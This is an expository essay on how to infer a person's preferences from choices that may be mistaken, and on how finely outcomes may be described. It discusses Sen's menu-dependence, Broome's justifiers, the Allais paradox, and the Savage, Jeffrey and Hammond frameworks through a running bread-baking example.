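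Once we recognise the mistake, we can learn more about what she wants. After six heads, Fiona would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the reverse. Since she thinks tails is more likely, she must prefer blueberries. We couldn't have drawn this conclusion if we had explained her bets by a taste for betting against streaks. *Human irrationality* (2021) has a similar example, in which someone has to choose a path near a hole. A rational person would keep away from the hole wherever the larger reward was, so we couldn't learn anything about the rewards from her path. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so we can learn from her path which reward is larger, but only if we know she is an optimist.

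Köszegi and Rabin also discuss a case much like Ana's, in which small investors lose a large part of their returns to the costs of frequent trading. The investors may enjoy trading, or they may overestimate the shares they buy. If they also bet that those shares will beat others, that would strongly suggest they are misjudging the shares. The test isn't perfect, because an investor with money in the market may value an extra dollar more when prices fall, and her bets will partly reflect that.

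We could ask Ana to bet on what the neighbour would pay for an hour of bookkeeping. A bet on how quickly she can bake would be riskier to use, because she might hurry to win and because people in the experiments on control were willing to pay to bet on themselves.

Finding a mistake doesn't always tell us what someone wants. A pregnant woman would choose to give birth without anaesthetics, and predicts that she will, but then asks for them during labour. She may have failed to imagine the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what she wants. Or she may have lacked the self-control to do what she really wanted, in which case her earlier choice is. Köszegi and Rabin accept that her behaviour fits both explanations, and suggest looking for other situations in which the two would lead to different choices.

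An apparent mistake can always be explained as rational by adding preferences. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), the same two economists show that any behaviour, combined with any claim about what makes people better off, is consistent with maximizing utility, because people may care about which options they have as well as which one they take. For example, someone who always shares when she can may enjoy giving, or may give only to avoid guilt and be happier without the chance. Any theory of mistakes can therefore be matched by one in which people choose rationally. The economists would choose between the two based on which is more psychologically realistic and predicts better in new cases, and they allow that this sometimes favours the rational one.

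### Suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, judge welfare from choices alone to avoid guessing what people really want. They count x as better than y for someone if she never chooses y when x is available. If Ana sometimes bakes and sometimes buys when both are possible, her choices don't settle which is better for her.

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices in which a person misperceived her options, perhaps because she overlooked or forgot something or predicted the consequences wrongly, to get clearer answers. Suppose somebody chooses x after hearing the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should follow the choice of x. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made under suspect conditions and contradicted by the person's choices under better ones. American visitors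 to Britain, for example, sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. We needn't add a term for the danger to their utility function, since they choose differently when they notice the cars.

To show that a choice is suspect, an economist may use brain scans, a test of what the person knew, or her statement that she had misunderstood. This evidence can justify ignoring a choice, but it normally can't replace one. If Ana gets the neighbour's rate wrong in a quiz, we should ignore the loaves she baked while she had it wrong and look at what she does once she knows the correct rate.

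This works well for mistakes about facts, but it is harder to apply if Ana knows all the facts and is baking because she can't face her tax return. Bernheim and Rangel say that impairments that keep people from doing what they want may also be relevant, but we can't identify one without knowing what Ana wants.

They also consider keeping only the choices that fit together, or following what a person usually does and ignoring the exceptions. But every choice is consistent on its own, so we would need to decide how many have to fit together. The exceptions may also be the better guide. Ana might bake for fifty weeks and buy bread only in the two weeks after she has added up her hours.

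### Evidence that can break the tie

None of this evidence refutes the result about planners and rewards, because Ana's policy already includes what she would do in every test. If she starts buying bread after learning the neighbour's rate, an observer can still say she enjoyed baking only while she didn't know the rate. We reject this because we assume people's tastes rarely work that way. Every test needs an assumption like this, and some of these assumptions are much safer than others.

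The most direct test is to tell Ana that her time is worth 2 an hour. If she then stops baking, she was probably making a mistake. This assumes that she understands and believes us, and that the information changes only her beliefs. It could also embarrass her if she hears it as a criticism of how she spends her afternoons, and she may then give up something she enjoyed. An experimenter could check for this by telling other bakers, in the same tone, something about bread that has no bearing on the cost. If Ana keeps baking, she may like it or may be acting from habit.

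Raising different costs by the same amount is a better test than raising the stakes. If baking cost 200 more than buying, Ana would stop even if she enjoyed it, and she would also have a good reason to check her figures. Suppose instead that flour and fuel go up by 1. If Ana undervalues her time, baking now costs 2.6 by her reckoning and buying 2.1, so she buys. If instead her oven becomes half an hour slower, she also loses 1 in earnings, but she counts this as only 0.1 and keeps baking. If she values her time correctly and likes baking, both changes raise the extra cost of baking from 4 to 5, so she should respond to both the same way. The test assumes that she doesn't enjoy the extra half hour of waiting. If she does, she will look like someone who undervalues her time.

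We could also ask Ana whether, on reflection, she approves of her baking. If we rely on her answer, we assume that her considered judgment has more authority than her choice in the kitchen. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that we can justify this assumption by appealing to choice. Preferring one of her choices to another is itself a choice, made under its own conditions, and we would need a further choice to show that it deserves priority. Such judgments can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects what people say about their values, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. We may learn more from Ana's reasons than from her approval. If she says she bakes because it is cheaper, we can check whether it is. If she says she likes the feel of the dough, we can see whether she acts like someone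 who does.

To tell whether Ana likes baking or undervalues her time, we can look for the same method term in her other choices. Someone who likes the feel of dough should be reluctant to use a bread machine, even a free one. Someone who bakes only to save money should accept it, since it saves her some effort and she has nothing against it. If Ana instead undervalues her time, we would expect her to also spend an hour crossing town to save 1 on petrol. Someone who knew her time was worth 2 an hour wouldn't do this unless she liked the trip. We are assuming that a liking or an error carries over between situations. It may not, because a person can be careful about her time at work and careless at home.

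*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) suggests that we can also infer some of a person's values from others. If Miriam gets a flu shot, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and therefore that she values not having the flu. This assumes that her values fit together as means and ends. If Ana baked for her health or her budget, we could check whether she cares about these elsewhere. This approach helps less if she likes kneading for its own sake, because that liking needn't follow from anything else she values.

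## How finely outcomes may be described

We can look for the same preference in Ana's other choices only if we know when she is facing the same option again. If a loaf baked on Sunday and a loaf baked on Wednesday count as different outcomes, she can want one and not the other without contradicting herself. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem mainly through consistency conditions on a person's choices from different menus.

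Let C(S) be the options that someone would be willing to take from a menu S. According to the weak axiom of revealed preference, if she takes x from one menu and rejects y, she never takes y from a menu that also contains x:

if x ∈ C(S), y ∈ S and y ∉ C(S), then y ∉ C(T) for every menu T that contains x.

Sen's Property alpha is about menus that shrink. If she is willing to take x from a large menu T, she should also be willing to take it from any smaller menu S that contains x and only some of the other options in T:

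if x ∈ C(T) and x ∈ S ⊆ T, then x ∈ C(S).

Similarly, if the tallest person in Yorkshire lives in Leeds, she is also the tallest person in Leeds. Anyone who breaks Property alpha also breaks the weak axiom, because they choose some y over x from the small menu and then choose x from the large one, even though y is there.

Both conditions hold for a person who gives each option a fixed number and takes whichever has the highest, since removing other options doesn't change the numbers. So if somebody breaks either condition, no fixed utility function over those options can represent her choices.

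### The last mango

Sen's 1997 paper, which contains the garden chair example, also describes a basket of fruit. A guest prefers mangoes to apples, but she doesn't want to take the last mango and leave the others without one. If the basket holds one mango and two apples, she takes an apple. If it holds two mangoes and two apples, she takes a mango and doesn't mind which. So she is willing to take a particular mango from the larger basket but not from the smaller one, which breaks Property alpha. She also breaks the weak axiom, because she takes that mango over an apple in one case and the apple over that mango in the other.

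Her behaviour is perfectly sensible. Her preferences are menu-dependent, meaning that how she ranks two fruits depends on what else is in the basket.

The guest satisfies both conditions if we describe her options more finely, so that a mango from the small basket and a mango from the large basket are different options. She then rejects one option and takes another. Sen objects that the conditions now have nothing to test. They compare how someone treats the same option in different menus, but no option now appears in more than one menu, so even a guest who picked her fruit by rolling a die would satisfy them.

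Many theorists have relied on consistency conditions to keep the idea of maximizing utility from being empty. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper denies that these conditions can do this, partly because the usual ones overlook how preferences depend on the way people conceive of their options. Two guests may look at the same mango, and only one of them may think of it as the last mango. An observer has to know how a guest thinks of it before he can apply Property alpha, and he can't learn that from a single choice.

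Sen also considers a guest who ranks mangoes above apples in every basket but follows a rule that permits only some of the fruit. She takes the best of what it permits. His Theorem 6.1 shows that for any single menu, some "as if" preference would lead to the same choice without the rule. We can construct one by ranking every permitted option above every forbidden one and keeping the order among the permitted options. For the small basket, this preference puts apples above the mango.

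Theorem 6.2 shows that a single preference may not explain the choices from every menu. Suppose one did explain the guest's choices. Because she is willing to take either mango from the large basket, nothing in that basket can rank above the first mango. Everything in the small basket is also in the large one, so she should be willing to take that mango from the small basket too, but she isn't. An observer can always explain her choice by a taste for apples after seeing one basket, but not after seeing both.

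### Maurice's circle

Menus of two options can cause the same trouble. Mamou (2018) retells another of Sen's examples in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. A friend offers you two desserts and keeps the one you leave. You would take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but between the two apples, you would take the small one to be polite. Your preferences run in a circle, so they aren't transitive. If your friend offered all three desserts at once, any choice would violate Property alpha, because you would refuse each dessert in one of the pairs.

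The philosopher John Broome built an argument about rationality on a similar case in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains the reasons of its main character, Maurice. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't strike him as cowardly, only as cultured. If ≻ means "ranks above", his preferences are

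home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

To remove the circle, we can split "home" into two outcomes, depending on whether staying there is cowardly:

home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice.

Ana's preferences could also form a circle. Suppose she would rather bake than go to the shop, and would rather go to the shop than accept a loaf from her neighbour, because she doesn't like owing favours. But if her only options are baking and the neighbour's loaf, she takes the loaf, because she thinks it would be a snub to refuse a kind offer and then spend three hours baking. She doesn't think going to the shop would be a snub, because she can say she was going out anyway. We can remove the circle by treating baking with a snub and baking without one as different outcomes.

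But we can do this for anyone. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who only wants a high return on his shares. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. We can split Fiat into "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen", and his circle disappears as well. If we also split the other two shares, his three choices involve six different outcomes, each appearing only once. Transitivity applies only when two comparisons share an outcome, so his choices cannot violate it.

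### Broome's principle

Broome would therefore limit redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. We could instead allow any redescription but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when no justifier separates them. Broome regards this as essentially the same condition.

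Broome holds that a justifier, a difference that warrants treating two outcomes as distinct, must make one outcome better or worse than the other. If Maurice really would be a coward to stay at home, his cowardice makes that outcome worse, so he may count it as a separate outcome. A Fiat share pays the same whichever share Herb turned down for it, so Herb may not count owning it as a different outcome depending on which share he turned down.

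In Ana's original choice between baking and buying, the principle lets us distinguish the two loaves if she enjoys kneading, because baking then makes her afternoon better. We can't distinguish them on the grounds that she believes baking is cheaper, since her mistake about the value of her time doesn't make the baked loaf any better. In her circle, refusing the neighbour's offer is plausibly a justifier if it would hurt the neighbour. If the neighbour wouldn't care, the only remaining candidate is Ana's embarrassment, and it is less clear whether that is a justifier.

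Filipović presses this difficulty with another version of Maurice. If this Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after turning down a chance to climb one. If his feeling is a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred isn't one too. If it isn't, Maurice has to ignore something he minds, and we need to explain why it is rational for him to end up with an option he likes less. Filipović thinks we can't settle this by asking whether feeling silly really makes his evening worse. To answer that, we would first need to know whether it is reasonable for Maurice to distinguish the two evenings, which is what we were trying to find out. Even the original case is uncertain. Mamou takes the principle to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome, whereas Filipović thinks Broome would separate them if staying at home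 is in fact cowardly.

A more general objection is that decision theorists usually try not to judge what people want. They follow David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. On the moderate version of this view, any preference is acceptable by itself, and only a combination of preferences can be irrational. Broome's principle conflicts with this, because it forbids Herb to prefer one Fiat share to the other however well that preference fits with his other preferences. Broome accepts the conflict and argues that a moderate Humean must concede either that rationality doesn't restrict people's choices at all or that some preferences are irrational in themselves.

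Broome's principle would also change the argument about efficiency. The LessWrong commenter says the efficient method is the one that ranks highest once we count everything the agent values. Under the principle, we could count only what it is reasonable for her to value. Ana's liking for kneading would still count, but a bare preference for loaves with an odd number of bubbles probably wouldn't, however strong it was.

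Judgements about good reasons also vary with the setting. Filipović points out that staying at home is cowardly partly because of what people around Maurice expect, so someone in a different setting could have the same preferences for the same reasons and be irrational. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to apply to any agent, whatever its values. It matters less to a friend giving advice, who has to judge people's reasons anyway.

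### Imagined choices

James Dreier, who is sympathetic to Hume's view, suggests a different test in *Rational preference* (1996). If Maurice's ranking is transitive after we split "home", he must prefer staying at home without cowardice to going mountaineering. He can imagine this choice but never face it, because if he could go mountaineering, staying at home would be cowardly. Dreier calls such a preference non-practical. If Maurice would stay at home once he sets the cowardice aside, his preferences are transitive, but if he would still go mountaineering, they are circular even after the redescription.

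For Ana's circle, we would ask whether she would rather bake than accept the neighbour's loaf if baking weren't a snub. The test adds little when she chooses between baking and buying, because she can actually choose between those two outcomes.

Mamou objects by describing Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home, so given that choice she stays. She wouldn't prefer an evening at home to the mountains under any description, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, though her preferences seem just as reasonable.

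The problem seems to be where we apply the test. For Mauricette, we should split Rome instead of home. Her ranking is then Rome without homesickness, mountaineering, home, and Rome with homesickness. This implies that she prefers Rome without homesickness to staying at home, which is probably true. Mamou anticipates this kind of reply and answers that people would then have to check a great many imagined preferences. If we describe each of three options by the alternative it was paired with, we get six outcomes and 15 pairs of them, of which only three are real choices. Ten options give 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs, of which 45 are real choices. But we can wait until someone's choices seem circular, and then ask only about the few pairs that matter.

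A better objection, from Filipović, is that Herb passes Dreier's test. Herb can sincerely say that he would prefer Fiat, considered as an alternative to Renault, to a Volkswagen share. The test excludes people who haven't noticed that their preferences are circular or don't care about the comparison that makes them so, but it doesn't exclude someone who cares about a silly comparison. The test also relies on what people report about choices they can't make, so an observer who has only people's behaviour can't use it.

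### Properties that turn up again

As Mamou describes it, Philip Pettit's proposal is to decide which outcomes are the same by looking at the properties that make people want or avoid them. For example, if John would like to see a film tonight but his mother wants to spend the evening with him, going out has one property that attracts him and another that puts him off. Decision theory can't supply these properties, so Pettit would take them from our everyday understanding of why people act. Mamou finds this reliance on everyday psychology poorly supported. Filipović doubts that the proposal can help a theory of how people should choose, since Pettit concludes that decision theory isn't a practical guide.

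Properties are still useful because the same one can appear in many menus. Suppose Sen's guest values a mango at 10, an apple at 6 and going without at 0, and that being the last of its kind lowers a fruit's value to her by p. She takes an apple from a basket with one mango and two apples, so p must be at least 4. If the next basket holds one mango and one apple, each is the last of its kind, so they are worth 10 − p and 6 − p, and she should take the mango if p is less than 10. We couldn't have predicted this from separate values for "this mango from this basket", because the basket is new. A guest who strictly follows a rule against taking the last of anything would leave both.

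This approach can also replace some of Dreier's imagined choices with real ones. Suppose Maurice has already climbed the mountain twice this year, so nobody, himself included, would think him a coward for staying at home. If he still goes, cowardice doesn't explain his circle. Ana's neighbour could leave spare loaves on the wall for anyone who wants one, and nobody would feel snubbed if Ana baked. If Ana now bakes, we have some evidence that she was avoiding a snub. The relevant property in her original choice may be that she made the bread by hand. If so, she should also want to make her own rolls.

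We can't test Herb like this, because he hates buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen, and that can happen only when those two shares are on offer. Filipović adds a version in which Herb thinks that Italian car shares do worse than German ones because of the two countries' relations in the Second World War. Nationality is at least a property that other shares have. But if Herb wants only a high return, he must expect Volkswagen to pay more than Fiat, Renault more than Volkswagen, and Fiat more than Renault. These beliefs contradict one another, and splitting the outcomes doesn't help, because by his own account an outcome is just an amount of money.

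Looking for recurring properties often shows us whether a redescription has content, but not whether it is reasonable. Someone might care deeply about something that comes up only once in her life, and it would be strange to call her irrational just because we can't test her twice.

### Leaving the description to the agent

Mamou thinks the limits on redescription belong to a separate theory. In a textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball, we assume that the person cares only about the money. If she also likes looking at red balls, the outcome should have included the colour from the start. On this view, a decision theorist always assumes that the description contains everything relevant to the agent. Maurice can't claim that the list with one "home" and the list with two are both complete. Once we know which list is complete, we can say whether his preferences are transitive.

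Mamou separates the two theories so that we can tell a bad description from a bad decision. If we judged both by one theory, anyone who chose inconsistently could blame the description. For example, people tend to prefer a certain result to a gamble when the result is described as saving 200 of 600 patients, but prefer the gamble when the same result is described as 400 patients dying. We can call this inconsistent only if we assume that they don't care about the difference between "saved" and "not dying".

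Filipović replies that Herb will say the rejected share is relevant to him, so we still need rules about what may go into a description. This is right if we accept whatever Herb says. But Filipović also says that Herb's only aim is a high return, which the rejected share doesn't affect. Either Herb has described his aim correctly and has no grounds for splitting the outcomes, or he has a second, odd aim and his preferences aren't circular. Mamou's view lets us insist that he choose one description and keep to it. Likewise, Ana can't call the two loaves identical when comparing prices and different when explaining why she baked.

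The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory in which a person can rank coarse and fine descriptions together. The value of a coarse outcome is then an average of the finer ones it includes:

Des(home) = Des(home without cowardice) × P(no cowardice | home) + Des(home with cowardice) × P(cowardice | home).

Suppose staying at home is worth 10 to Maurice if it isn't cowardly and 1 if it is, while Rome is worth 7 and mountaineering 4. If the two ways of staying at home are equally likely, "home" is worth 5.5, which puts it between Rome and mountaineering. Once he knows the alternative to staying at home, one of the probabilities is 1, and "home" has the value of that finer outcome. The formula therefore makes the two levels of description consistent. But as Mamou points out, we still have to decide whether to include cowardice in the description at all.

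### Giving up transitivity

Filipović would rather keep the plain outcomes and accept that rationality requires transitivity only in some areas of life. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann 2022) also argues that transitivity applies only in some cases. We could then say that Maurice is rational without redescribing the outcomes, and still criticise Herb if we think transitivity applies to investments.

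Intransitive preferences would undermine the argument about efficiency, because a utility function can represent someone's preferences only if they are transitive. If Ana prefers baking to buying, buying to getting the neighbour's loaf, and getting the neighbour's loaf to baking, then for each method there is another she prefers, so none is the most efficient relative to her values.

*Rational choice* proposes a condition that doesn't imply Property alpha but still rules out some patterns of choice. If a person's choices can lead her to an outcome through a series of decisions, she should also be willing to choose it directly from all the outcomes the series could have led to. Suppose Ana picks between two methods and then between the winner and the third, each time considering only the two in front of her. If she starts with baking and buying, she ends up with the neighbour's loaf. If she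 starts with buying and the neighbour's loaf, she ends up baking, and if she starts with the neighbour's loaf and baking, she ends up buying. She therefore meets the condition only if she is willing to take any of the three when all are available.

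## Expected utility when the method is part of the outcome

The conditions on choices from menus leave out risk. For gambles, decision theorists add the independence axiom. If p, q and r are gambles, α is a probability above 0, and ≽ means "ranks at least as high as", the axiom requires that

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

Here αp + (1 − α)r is a gamble that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. If Ana prefers a loaf to a cake, she should also prefer a half chance of a loaf to a half chance of a cake, as long as the other half brings the same thing in both cases. Someone maximizes expected utility if their ranking of gambles satisfies this axiom and is also complete, transitive and continuous (tiny changes in probability never cause sudden reversals).

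Decision theorists call this approach consequentialist because it ranks options only by their possible consequences and the probabilities of those consequences. (In ethics, the word usually describes a view about which acts are right.) Someone who includes the method in the outcome can still call herself a consequentialist, since "a loaf that I baked" now counts as a consequence. But consequentialism in this broader sense rules out less, and some of the theory's main proofs rely on the restrictions it drops.

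### One treat and two children

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a choice between giving something to one person, giving it to another, and tossing a coin to decide. Another economist, Mark Machina, later turned this into a story about a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either.

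The mother is indifferent between Abigail getting the treat (A) and Benjamin getting it (B). If we mix each of these half and half with B, independence requires her to be indifferent between ½A + ½B and ½B + ½B. The first mixture is the coin toss and the second is just B, so she should be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving Benjamin the treat. She prefers the toss, so she violates independence. The same problem shows up in her utilities. If A and B are each worth 10, the toss is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, and no choice of numbers can make it worth more than both.

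Including the method in the outcome removes the violation of expected utility theory. "Abigail gets the treat by a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" become separate outcomes, and likewise for Benjamin. If the outcomes with a toss have a utility of 12 and the others 10, the toss has an expected utility of 12, compared with 10 for picking either child directly.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why the toss might deserve the extra 2. They suggest that a chance of getting something can be valuable in itself, and that a 50% chance of it is often worth more than half as much as having it. Suppose that a chance x of the treat is worth √x to a child. Handing it to Benjamin gives a total of 0 + 1 = 1, while the toss gives √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether we should count such chances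 as part of the outcomes or give up the axiom.

The mother loses nothing by being fair, but in a case of Sen's, fairness lowers the chance of saving a life. Dr Chang has two dying patients and enough medicine for one. If he had to name a patient, he would name the one with the slightly better chance of recovery, but he would rather decide by lottery. Suppose the medicine would save one patient with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.90. A coin toss then saves a patient with probability 0.925. If a life saved is worth 1, he prefers the toss only if its value to him as a method is more than 0.025.

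We still have to say what he values about the lottery. He may think that both patients deserve a chance, in which case he would object to a colleague picking one. Or he may not want to be the one who decides who dies, in which case he would be just as happy for a colleague to pick, even an hour before anyone examined the patients. "By a lottery" is therefore too crude a description of the method for predicting what he would do without a coin.

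### Regret and the Allais paradox

The best-known violation of independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Option B | nothing | $5m | $1m |
| Option C | $1m | $1m | nothing |
| Option D | nothing | $5m | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. But A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11, as do C and D, and on those tickets A is the same as C and B is the same as D. Under independence, the tickets on which two options agree should not affect which one we prefer, so someone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

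One explanation is regret. A person who takes B and draws ticket 1 ends up with nothing after turning down a certain million. Let nothing be worth 0, a million 1 and five million v, and let regret take r off the value of getting nothing in option B. She prefers A to B if

1 > 0.1v + 0.89 − 0.01r, that is, r > 10v − 11,

and D to C if 0.1v > 0.11, that is, v > 1.1. Both can hold, so her choices no longer violate expected utility theory.

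These formulas also show how much regret we have to assume. If v is 1.11, r only has to exceed 0.1, but if v is 1.5, r has to exceed 4, which makes the regret more than four times as bad as missing out on a million. It's hard to believe that someone who just feels foolish for a while regrets the outcome that much.

We also assumed that she feels no such regret in option D. But if she takes D and sees that she has drawn ticket 1, she knows that C would have made her a millionaire. If this bothers her as much as it would in B, the second condition becomes 0.1v − 0.01r > 0.11, which contradicts the first. So the explanation works only if she particularly minds having given up a guaranteed million, or if she wouldn't find out what C would have paid. We could test the second possibility by promising to show everyone their ticket. If her preference for D then disappears, she minded learning what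 she had missed.

### Savage's impossible acts

Redescribing the outcomes saves independence, but it causes trouble in the best-known proof that a person has utilities and probabilities at all. Leonard Savage published that proof in 1954. He starts with a set of states, which are the ways the world might turn out, and a set of outcomes. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. If Ana's oven may be broken, her acts look like this:

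| | Oven works | Oven is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Bake | baked loaf | no loaf |
| Buy | bought loaf | bought loaf |

Savage assumes that Ana can rank every function from states to outcomes, not just these two. With two states and three outcomes, there are 3² = 9 functions. One gives her a home-baked loaf whether or not the oven works, and another gives her one only if the oven is broken. If we add a state in which all the bread in the house came from the shop, she also has to rank acts that give her a home-baked loaf in that state. Broome calls Savage's assumption the rectangular field assumption in *Weighing Goods*, because the acts fill a complete grid in which any outcome can go in any column.

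The proof needs these strange acts for several purposes. To compare two outcomes independently of Ana's beliefs, Savage has her compare constant acts, which lead to the same outcome in every state. In *Context-Dependent Utilities*, Gaifman and Liu call the assumption that every outcome has a constant act "highly problematic" and point out that Savage doesn't list it among his postulates.

Savage also uses hypothetical acts to find out what Ana believes. To test whether she thinks a working oven is as likely as a broken one, we take two outcomes she isn't indifferent between, such as a baked loaf and no loaf. We then offer her a choice between two gambles. One gives her the better outcome if the oven works and the worse one if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. She should be indifferent between the gambles exactly when she thinks the two states are equally likely. We could run this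 test with sums of money, but one of Savage's postulates requires it to give the same answer for every such pair of outcomes, including baked loaves. To measure how far apart two outcomes are in utility, we also need gambles that combine them with other outcomes in any proportion.

Many of these gambles are possible. Ana can toss a coin, then bake if it lands heads and buy if it lands tails. A simple liking for kneading therefore causes little trouble for expected utility theory, particularly if Ana can imagine a friend lending her an oven. Outcomes that mention chance cause more trouble. The constant act for "Abigail gets the treat by a fair toss" gives Abigail the treat however the coin lands, but then the toss isn't fair. The mother can't rank this act even in her imagination, because its description contradicts itself.

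According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, we can get a similar result without the rectangular field assumption if we add some structure elsewhere. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) proposes a separate set of outcomes for each state, motivated mainly by the risk of death or serious injury. "Baked loaf" could then belong only to the states with a working oven. To connect the states, we would ask Ana to imagine choosing how likely they are. She might, for example, prefer a higher chance of a working oven and a baked loaf to a higher chance of a broken oven and a bought one. She would have to imagine controlling whether the oven breaks, but not baking in a broken one.

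### Ranking propositions instead

Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, gets rid of the impossible gambles altogether. As Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains, a person in this theory ranks propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". If A and B can't both be true, the averaging formula that we used for Maurice's evening at home becomes

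U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

We can divide the swim into a swim with cramp and a swim without, then divide the swim with cramp according to whether she drowns. In Bolker's version we can always divide further, so no proposition is a final outcome whose value is independent of her beliefs.

Ranking propositions suits method terms well, because "I bake a loaf by hand" is a proposition like any other and we don't have to assign it to a state where it couldn't be true. If Ana gives zero probability to baking in a broken oven, we leave that proposition out of her ranking. An averaging axiom replaces independence, and requires "A or B" to rank between A and B, or level with both if the agent is indifferent between them. The mother satisfies this axiom, because "one of the children gets the treat by a toss" isn't the disjunction of "I pick Abigail" and "I pick Benjamin", so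 it needn't rank between them.

The price is that her preferences no longer fix her utilities and probabilities as tightly. Set the scale so that a proposition that is bound to be true has utility 0. We can then replace P and U by

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + cU(A)) and U′(A) = aU(A) / (1 + cU(A)),

for any positive a and any c that keeps 1 + cU(A) above 0 for every proposition, and the ranking stays the same. With a = 1 and c = ½, both halves of this table describe the same Ana:

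| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana bakes | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Ana buys | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Ana goes without | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

"Ana bakes or buys" is worth 1/2 on the first scale and 2/5 on the second, which puts it between baking and buying on both. But on the first scale, the gap between baking and buying equals the gap between buying and going without, while on the second it is only a third as large. If we know only how Ana ranks propositions, we can't say how large her method term is compared with anything else she cares about, so calling the term "just large enough" is even less meaningful than before.

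Broome notes that the looseness disappears if Ana's utilities have no upper or lower limit. We could also ask her how likely she thinks the options are. If she says baking and going without are equally likely, only the first half of the table fits her answer.

Jeffrey's theory has another drawback as a guide to action. In Broome's example, twins who think alike must each act nice or nasty, and neither can influence the other. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If they differ, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one nothing. If you are 90 per cent sure that your twin will do as you do, acting nice has a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and acting nasty 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet whatever your twin does, you get more by being nasty. Broome concludes that the objection may count against the theory as an account of decisions but not as an account of which news would be good.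 For a method term, we therefore have to separate how good a method is to choose from how good it is to learn that it was chosen. If Ana bakes mostly on days when she feels well, "I bake today" is good news about her health, and its value goes up even if she gets nothing out of baking.

### Hammond's decision trees

Savage and Jeffrey both start from axioms about preferences, and someone who values fairness or dislikes regret can simply reject them. The economist Peter Hammond tried in 1988 to derive independence from assumptions that are harder to reject. He considers decision trees, in which some branching points are choices and others are chance events, and each path ends in a consequence. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, gives three axioms:

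- *Unrestricted domain*: a person's rule for choosing covers every logically possible finite tree, with any of the consequences at the end of any path.
- *Consistency*: at each choice in a tree, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- *Consequentialism*: if the same gambles over consequences are available in two trees, the rule leads to the same ones in both.

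A tree that begins with a chance event shows how independence follows. With probability α the person chooses between p and q, and otherwise she gets r.

1. By consistency, she chooses between p and q as if nothing had gone before.
2. Seen from the start, the tree as a whole can lead to either αp + (1 − α)r or αq + (1 − α)r.
3. Another tree offers those two gambles directly, before any chance event.
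4. The two trees make the same gambles available, so by consequentialism she must end up with the same ones in both.
5. She therefore accepts αp + (1 − α)r over αq + (1 − α)r exactly when she accepts p over q.

The three axioms also imply that her choices reveal a complete and transitive ranking. They don't imply that she maximizes expected utility, because she could still care about one prize so much that no amount of another makes up for the slightest loss in its probability. Adding a continuity axiom rules this out and implies that she maximizes expected utility.

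Suppose Benjamin gets the treat if the mother's coin lands tails, and she decides what to do if it lands heads. She doesn't mind who gets the treat, so by consistency she may give it to Benjamin after heads as well, which means he gets it for certain. By consequentialism, giving it to him outright must then be acceptable even when she could toss a coin instead, but the mother would accept only the toss.

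If we include the path in the consequences, her options after heads become "Abigail gets the treat, as the toss decided" and "Benjamin gets the treat, although he lost the toss". She prefers the first, so she no longer has to break any of the axioms. But Hammond's proof no longer applies to her, because step 4 needs two trees that lead to the same consequences along different paths. If each consequence includes a record of its path, there are no such trees, and consequentialism never applies to a pair of different trees. We could insist on an unrestricted domain and put "as the toss decided" at the end of a path without a toss, but then we would be asking her to choose between contradictions, as Savage did.

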